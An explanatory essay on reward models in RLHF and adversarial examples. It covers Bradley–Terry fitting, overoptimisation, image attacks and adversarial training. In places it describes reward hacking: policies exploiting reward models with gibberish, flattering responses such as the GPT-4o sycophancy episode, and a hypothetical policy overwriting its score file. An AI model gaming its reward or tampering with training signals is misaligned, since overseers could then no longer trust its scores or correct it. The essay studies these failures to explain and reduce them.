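# Adversarial inputs to neural reward models, and what retraining on them can and cannot fix

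## What a reward model is and how training uses it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use that number to train the policy, the network that generates the responses. Training makes high-scoring kinds of response more frequent and low-scoring kinds rarer. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that a program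 can check, such as whether the final answer is right. They use reward models where no such check exists, for instance to score tone, helpfulness or the quality of a poem.

### Why a network does the scoring

Training uses a reward model because asking people to judge every response would take too much of their time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called doing so "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn. In its experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds per pair. A network fitted to those choices then scored everything else the system did. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and the experiments with human raters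 needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

Reward models are trained on human judgments because, for most tasks, nobody knows how to write down a formula for good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg even if they can't define one.

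Having people score every response is also impractical when training language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods ChatGPT inherited. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, which included rankings of responses to 33,207 prompts for training the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage then required scores for 256,000 newly generated responses, in batches of 512. The policy changed after every batch, so nobody could have rated the responses in advance. At one minute per response, human scoring would have taken more than 4,000 hours for a single run, with the computers idle in between. A reward model scores responses almost instantly, and developers can reuse it. OpenAI trained policies of three sizes against one reward model.

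A drawback of training with a reward model is that nearly all the scores are extrapolations, because people judged only a fixed set of responses and the model scores the rest.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Labellers mostly compare responses rather than grade them. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful. The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

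The network itself usually starts life as a language model. Developers take off the final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and attach a small layer that outputs a single number, typically computed at the last token of the response. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to human choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The model sets

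$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a labeller picks $y_c$ is 50%. If $y_c$ scores 2 points higher, the chance is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. If the gap is 4 points, it is about 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points also gives a probability of winning.

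Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 when the network scores the labeller's choice 2 points above the alternative, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below. The gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the labeller's choice, so it is about seven times as large in the second case (0.88 against 0.12). Pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it.

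The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 103 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, states as a proposition that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A poem that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 3. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by the labellers averaged zero.

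The loss includes only responses that somebody put into a pair, so every other response gets whatever score the fitted weights happen to produce.

That number is quite good on ordinary responses, given how much people disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted preference in their formula never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward.

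### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model is fitted, developers hold it fixed and look for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses over the training prompts. In the right-hand term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the instruction-following model from which training began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for this divergence. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include such a KL penalty.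 Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce overoptimisation, in which further training raises the score but makes the responses worse. The objective for their main models also had a third term, which rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. The arbitrary offset per prompt does not matter here, since it adds the same amount to the score of every response to that prompt.

In practice the training program estimates the penalty from the sampled responses. For each response, it divides the probability under the policy by the probability under the reference, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by $\beta$. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. If training had made a response a thousand times more probable, the penalty would be $0.02 \times 6.9$, or about 0.14 points. The penalty would cancel a gain of 2 points only if the logarithm reached 100, which happens in a 300-token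 response if each token has become about 40% more probable. A penalty this small lets the policy move far from the reference to gain reward.

Reinforcement learning, one of the two usual ways to raise the score, changes the policy's weights in a loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an extra network to estimate the expected score and limits the size of each update. A more recent algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not need the extra network. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with eight responses per prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so it reinforces a response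 only if it scores above the average for its prompt. This suits a reward model trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This still shifts the output away from what the policy would ordinarily produce. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the shift as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly, from about 6 for a thousand samples to about 10 for sixty thousand.

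Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further by the same measure, because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. This affects which responses each method can find. A response that the original policy would produce once in a billion samples will almost never appear among a thousand, however highly the reward model would score it. Reinforcement learning can reach such a response gradually if the intermediate steps also score well.

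### What counts as an exploit

To show that a reward model has scored a response too highly, one must compare its score with the gold reward, which is the judgement the reward model is meant to imitate. In real training, the gold reward is the verdict that labellers would give under their instructions, and reward models exist to avoid the expense of obtaining it for every new response. Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They generated 100,000 preference pairs by marking whichever response this gold model scored higher as preferred, then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those pairs. This let them compare the gold score with the trained model's score at any point in training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, training reward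 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on data labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

Experiments that use a gold model of this kind treat its scores as correct by definition. The gold model is also a neural network, presumably with blind spots of its own, so these experiments measure how well one network imitates another. They don't measure how well either network matches human judgments.

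An exploit is a response that the reward model scores highly and the gold reward scores poorly, relative to other responses to the same prompt. The comparison is necessary because the scores have no fixed meaning on their own. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests. The looser one requires only a pair of responses that the reward model and the gold reward rank in opposite orders. Two similar responses can pass this test by chance, so the paper adds a stricter one for experiments with a gold model. The reward model must score the response above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt, and the response's gold reward must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below their average gold reward.

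An attack's success rate depends heavily on the test used. When Bukharin and colleagues tried Textfooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, it succeeded on 18.8% of held-out prompts under the looser test and on none under the stricter one. Much of what the looser test counts as success is probably ordinary ranking error, which is common in any predictor with around 70% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found an unmistakable exploit when they got a top-ranked reward model to score strings of gibberish above answers written by GPT-5.

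### Failures that are not exploits

Reward hacking is a broader term for any case in which a policy raises its measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, including cases where the fault lies outside the reward model.

The instructions given to labellers may not match what the developers want. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that order in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They knew about the mismatch and left it to future work. If a user asks for help with something harmful, the policy complies, and the reward model gives the response a high score, that score correctly matches the gold reward, because labellers following the training instructions would also have scored it highly.

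Labellers may also make mistakes by their own standards. For example, someone comparing two answers about a medicine, with no time to look anything up, picks the more fluent one without noticing that the dose is wrong. With enough labels like that, a reward model that accurately reproduces the labellers' judgments will score fluent errors highly.

Tampering bypasses the reward model. Suppose a policy can run commands during training and overwrites the file where the training program stores its scores. The reward model may have computed an accurate, low score, but the training algorithm never receives it.

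From the outside, a fault in the labels or instructions can be hard to tell from an exploit of the reward model. Lambert recounts an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it answered with admiration. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. The fault would then be in the labels or the instructions. If the labellers would have disliked flattery on this scale and a reward model scored it highly anyway, it was an exploit.

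One way to find out why a reward model scored a bad response highly is to show the response to the labellers who produced its training data, under the same instructions. If they reject it, the reward model has failed to imitate them. If they approve it, the next step is to tell them what they missed. If they then change their verdict, the response had fooled them. If they don't, the instructions are probably at fault.

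When labellers reject an exploit, they supply the correct label for it, so developers can add it to the preference data as a rejected response and retrain the reward model. Retraining does not fix the problem when the same labellers would approve the response again, and it cannot protect a score file that the policy can overwrite.

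## Adversarial examples in neural networks

Exploits of reward models belong to a wider family of failures that researchers first encountered in image classifiers. These networks take the pixels of a picture and return a probability for each label on a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make such a network give a wrong label they had chosen. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

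The search keeps the network's weights fixed and optimises the picture instead. With $x$ for the original pixels, $r$ for the change and $l$ for the wrong label, it minimises

$$c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\;l).$$

The loss falls as the network gives the label $l$ more probability, while the other term penalizes larger changes to the picture. The researchers adjusted $c$ to find the smallest change that still produced $l$. The search worked on every picture and every network they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled a set of pictures "ostrich" after changes that people can hardly see.

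Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) cut accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable to people, yet the network still got 51% right. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that nearly every ordinary picture has one nearby.

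### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected that guess and offered a simpler account. A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixels. If a change $\eta$ may move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest increase in the score comes from moving every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

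$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top\eta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ the average size of a weight. The change to any one pixel stays at $\varepsilon$ however large the picture is, but the change in the score grows in proportion to $n$.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The score then rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the log-odds of a label, this rise could take it from −5 to 5.5, and the label's probability from 0.7% to 99.6%. If the signs of the changes were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size the typical shift would be 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

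A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but the gradient of its training loss with respect to the input plays the same part. Writing $J$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label, the attack is

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation. With a perturbation size of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answer. It also raised the error rate of a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, so the weakness isn't peculiar to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks share it because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train.

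### Inputs far from all data

The examples so far are real pictures with small changes. A network can also give a confident answer to an input that resembles nothing in its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits. For 98.35% of them, it gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. The same year, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published unrecognisable images that networks also classified with high confidence.

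Linearity also offers an explanation for mistakes on noise images. A weighted sum keeps growing as the input moves along the weights, so a linear model gives its most extreme outputs far from the data. A later theorem establishes a similar result for networks of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near a stored point, made no mistakes on the noise images. However, they generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attack could not fit even their training data well.

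Exploits of a reward model resemble adversarial inputs that lie far from the data more closely than they resemble slightly altered real inputs. In the standard image attack, the altered picture must stay within $\varepsilon$ of a real one, but a policy in training can produce any string of tokens. The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model, but not how far a response lies from those that labellers compared. A classifier's confidence also cannot exceed 100%, whereas a reward model's score usually has no upper limit, so a response far from the data can outscore every response in it.

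The synonym swaps that Bukharin and colleagues tried, which stay near a real response, were far less successful than the gibberish of Zhang and colleagues. This difference suggests the same conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the two teams attacked different reward models under different tests.

### Why adversarial examples exist

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. A network of ReLU units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The paper followed the straight line from a natural picture to its adversarial version and found that the line crossed many regions. The borders were closer together in the fast-gradient direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the slope may change only a little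 at each border, and the small contributions would then still add up.

Results from adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels, are harder to reconcile with strict linearity. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on fast-gradient examples with a large $\varepsilon$ and found that they did not resist an attack that takes several smaller steps. If the loss were linear over the whole permitted range, one step would have reached the worst case. Linearity does explain why an attack that takes so little computation works and why the number of pixels matters, but not why a network is sensitive in some directions and not in others.

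In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced those directions to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is clearly above zero. It is non-robust if small permitted changes to the input can destroy that correlation. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, including patterns that people never notice.

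Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each training picture a random new label, altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it that label, and saved the altered picture with the new label. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled throughout. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "frog". Yet a new network trained only on this collection classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harder version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so their visible content was consistently matched with the wrong class. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly.

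The tiny perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. This doesn't explain every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran whose perturbations carry no such information. People can sometimes recognize the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the perturbations that several networks produced for one picture, which cancelled much of the noise and left visible frog shapes.

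The argument applies fairly directly to reward models. A reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss by rewarding any property of a text that correlates with being chosen, whether or not that property is why labellers chose the text.

A different explanation is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point was on. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 10 million random tests. But its decision boundary was wrong along most axes, so there were still points on the spheres that it would misclassify.

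The network can have an excellent test score and still make errors in most coordinate directions. Its boundary between the spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 was an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 = 1$. It classifies every point correctly only if each $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. A random point in many dimensions spreads its length over all the coordinates, so in practice the network classifies it correctly if the average of the $\alpha_i$ falls in that range. If $\alpha_1$ is 2, the point $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ on the inner sphere gives a sum of 2, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere. Random sampling would almost never produce that point, but a search can find it directly.

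High input dimension cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A classifier trained on it in the ordinary way was fairly robust, even though the images had as many pixels as before.

Recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Interpretability researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 512 units has room for 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but networks can represent more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Reading off concept $j$, with direction $v_j$ and activation $a_j$, then gives

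$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i),$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation vector and each $v_j$ has length 1. The sum is interference from other concepts. It stays small on natural inputs, because few concepts are active at once. An attack can activate many overlapping concepts together, in combinations that natural data never contains.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small artificial networks that had to represent $k$ classes in $m$ dimensions. When $m$ equalled $k$, no overlap was necessary, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When $m$ was smaller, attacks succeeded, and their directions matched those calculated from the overlaps with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97.

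The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes were squeezed into two dimensions before the final layer, overlaps among the class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Both figures cover only successful attacks, so attacks still worked with ten dimensions, even though overlap in the final layer explained little about them. Earlier layers may have contributed. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and they expect other causes to dominate in some networks.

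Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts in a network. In toy networks, it reduced the number of concepts stored per dimension. In ResNet18, a standard photograph classifier, they could estimate superposition only indirectly, through a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few concepts. This second network reconstructed the activations of robust classifiers more accurately, as would be expected if their concepts overlapped less. Attacked pictures also activated about 351 concepts in the last stage of the classifier, compared with 126 for clean ones. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability there. If superposition is a main cause, making a network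 more robust also reduces its capacity, because the network stores fewer overlapping concepts.

These explanations are compatible. Small changes add up because the network is approximately linear. The data contain useful but fragile patterns, and overlap inside the network may determine which changes add up fastest.

### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves and trained a network on each. Examples made with the smallest change that fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports that one fixed perturbation fools a network on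 most natural pictures and also works on other networks.

Networks with different architectures tend to make the same mistakes on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep network and a linear classifier agreed on the wrong label for 84.6% of the adversarial examples that both misclassified. They explained this by saying that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the shared mistakes come from non-robust features that different networks learn. They tested this by training five architectures on images altered and relabelled using a single network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. In the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues, transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced separately trained networks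 towards the same arrangement of overlaps between features.

Combining several networks gives only limited protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples aimed at the whole group and 87.9% of those aimed at a single member. Reward models fitted to the same preference pairs may well also be vulnerable to the same exploits.

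### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard formulation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

$S$ is the set of permitted changes, for instance all those that shift each pixel by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches $S$ for the change that gives the current network the highest loss $L$. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures the attack finds. If the worst-case loss for a picture is low enough, no change in $S$ can make the network misclassify it.

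That guarantee depends on how close the inner search gets to the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in $S$, takes repeated small fast-gradient steps, and moves the result back into $S$ whenever it falls outside. They ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several pictures, and for each picture the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. This suggests that PGD usually gets close to the worst case that gradient methods can find, though it doesn't rule out rare, much worse points.

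Network size also matters. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each point, not just the points themselves. Some small networks that classified digits accurately after ordinary training assigned every digit to the same class after PGD training.

The best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained models listed by RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the same limit of 8/255. The attacks therefore still make it misclassify about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The best ordinary classifier reaches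 99.5% on clean pictures.

Scores are lower on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, even with the limit halved to 4/255. The 30 models in Bunzel's analysis average 73.1% on clean pictures and 46.7% under attack. One of the better ones, a ConvNeXt network from 2023, scores 75.0% and 53.6% on a sample of 1,000 pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The newest models on Bunzel's list date from 2024, so later ones may score higher.

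Adversarial training reduces the problem rather than just hiding it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who attacked adversarially trained classifiers with changes much larger than those used in training, though still small compared with the usual difference between two photographs. The altered pictures also changed what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same size had no effect. But the protection is reliable only for changes within the set $S$ used in training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply when the changes were slightly larger than those it had trained on.

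Restricting changes to $S$ also lets the training program label the altered pictures automatically. Every change in $S$ is too small to alter what a picture shows, so the program can copy the original label. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubted that adversarial training could cope with an optimiser free to choose any input. There would be no obvious limit on the attacks to train against, and people would have to label them, which is slow and error-prone. A policy trained against a reward model comes close to that case, because it can produce gibberish that is not a slight alteration of any response somebody has already judged.

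Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of random noise, which are far from the data, until it no longer gave any digit a probability above one half on such images. Its accuracy on real digits did not suffer, but a single fast-gradient step from a noise image could still produce an image that fooled it.

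## Why high-scoring regions exist away from the training data

Preference data cover almost none of the responses that a reward model may have to score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the set of possible responses as $\mathcal{V}^H$, meaning every sequence of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a common size for current language models, and a length of 2,048 tokens, the number of sequences is

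$$128{,}000^{2{,}048} \approx 10^{10{,}460}.$$

The InstructGPT labellers ranked at most nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts, or fewer than 300,000 responses in total. Even a billion ranked responses would be about one in $10^{10{,}451}$ of the possible responses.

The training data don't determine the scores of these sequences. Two reward models can agree on every pair in the data and disagree completely about a response unlike any of them, and the training loss doesn't favor the one that scores that response low. The number of sequences alone doesn't show that anything goes wrong. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a network that had learned what makes a response good could score them correctly without having seen them, much as a classifier can label new photographs.

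### What the comparisons leave open

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out which parts of a score the data do settle, for a simplified reward model. They assume that the earlier layers of the network turn a prompt and response into a fixed list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, and that the score is a weighted sum of them, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry loss then depends on the weights $\theta$ only through

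$$\theta^\top\big(\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss does not depend on a feature's weight if the two responses in every pair have the same value of that feature. Suppose one feature measures how much of a response is in Thai, and every labelled response is in English. The data then provides no evidence about that feature's weight, which may keep its random starting value. A policy that begins to write Thai will gain or lose reward according to that value.

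For the other features, Zhu and colleagues give an error bound. With $\theta^\star$ for the true weights and $\hat\theta$ for the fitted ones, $n$ pairs give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\Sigma$ records how the paired responses differ in their features. The quantity on the left is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score gap, taken over the training pairs. It shrinks as the data grow, so the fitted model becomes accurate about comparisons like those in the data. It is zero for any error in a direction along which the pairs never differ, so the bound does not limit such errors at all.

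A small error by this measure can still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, for every $n$ above 1. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose labellers have compared two equally good answers, A and B, 10,000 times. They have compared a third answer, C, only once, with B. C's true reward is 2 points lower than B's, so under the Bradley–Terry model C wins that comparison 12% of the time. When it does, the training loss keeps falling as C's score rises, because C appears in no other comparison. The policy then always returns C and loses 2 points of true reward. The expected loss of reward is about 0.24 points, and further comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

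### A linear example

Errors also build up along directions that the data do cover, if there are many of them. Suppose each response has a helpfulness $h$ between 0 and 1, which is all that labellers care about. It also has 1,000 irrelevant features $q_i$, each between −1 and 1, such as how often it uses semicolons or whether its second sentence is longer than its first. The gold reward is $2h$, and the fitted reward model is

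$$\hat r = 2h + \sum_{i=1}^{1000} w_i q_i.$$

The reward model's weight on helpfulness is exactly right. The weights $w_i$ should be zero, but fitting them to a finite sample gives each a random error, here with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the labelled responses vary freely in every feature, fitting the model to about 23,000 preference pairs would leave errors of roughly this size.

In an ordinary response, the $q_i$ are +1 or −1 at random, so the errors mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}\times 0.01$, or about 0.32. If helpfulness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this reward model ranks about 85% of random pairs correctly. The best honest response has $h=1$ and scores about 2.

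A search that can choose the features does much better by setting each $q_i$ to the sign of its weight. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the total is

$$\sum_i |w_i| \approx 1000 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 8.0.$$

A response with these features and no helpfulness scores 8.0, while the best honest response scores 2.0. The reward model would predict that labellers prefer the unhelpful response 99.7% of the time. The linear explanation of adversarial images uses the same arithmetic.

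More data helps slowly, because the errors in the weights shrink only with the square root of the number of pairs. Reducing the total from 8.0 to 2 would take 16 times as many pairs, or about 370,000. With 10,000 irrelevant features, reaching 2 would take about 37 million.

Random sampling would practically never find the exploit, since the chance of getting all 1,000 signs right is about one in $10^{301}$. Gradual optimisation can reach it easily, because switching any one feature to the favoured sign raises the score by $2|w_i|$, or 0.016 on average, whatever the other features are, so no step requires accepting a lower score.

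The example is too pessimistic in some respects. It lets the search set every feature independently, but the features of a real text constrain one another, so a real response might capture only part of the 8.0. The formula also doesn't force helpfulness down. A response with $h=1$ and all the favoured signs would score 10 and be useful, though a little odd. Quality suffers when the features can't all fit in the same text, for instance when matching the whole pattern leaves no room for an answer. Matching the pattern can then add more to the score than answering does, because the irrelevant features can contribute 8 points and helpfulness only 2.

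The problem is also worse in real reward models than in this example. The example's weights are wrong only because of sampling noise, which more data would reduce. A real model has weights fitted to incidental correlations as well, and more data of the same kind would reinforce them.

### Deep networks far from their data

A ReLU network is linear only region by region. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what such a classifier does at great distances. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight ray. The network has finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a ray that leaves a region never enters it again. Beyond some distance, the ray must therefore stay in one region for good. There, the score of class $k$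 is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k,$$

with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The gap between the leading class and every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the probability that the network gives to the leading class approaches 100%. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect every normally trained network to meet.

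The same reasoning applies to a ReLU network with a single output, such as a simple reward model. Far enough out along any ray, its score keeps rising, keeps falling or, in exceptional cases, stays flat. If it rises, it eventually exceeds every score in the training data. The theorem doesn't establish how many rays the score rises along, and the training data don't directly determine this, because the outermost regions lie beyond them.

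To test how far from the training data a classifier becomes confident, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until a trained network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The resulting pixel values exceeded the permitted range, so the images were no longer valid. When the researchers moved the values back into the range, the MNIST network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

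This behaviour comes from the architecture rather than from having finite data. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network gives every class nearly the same probability once the input is far enough from all the network's stored points. Those networks have the accuracy problems that Goodfellow and colleagues found, so they are not an easy substitute.

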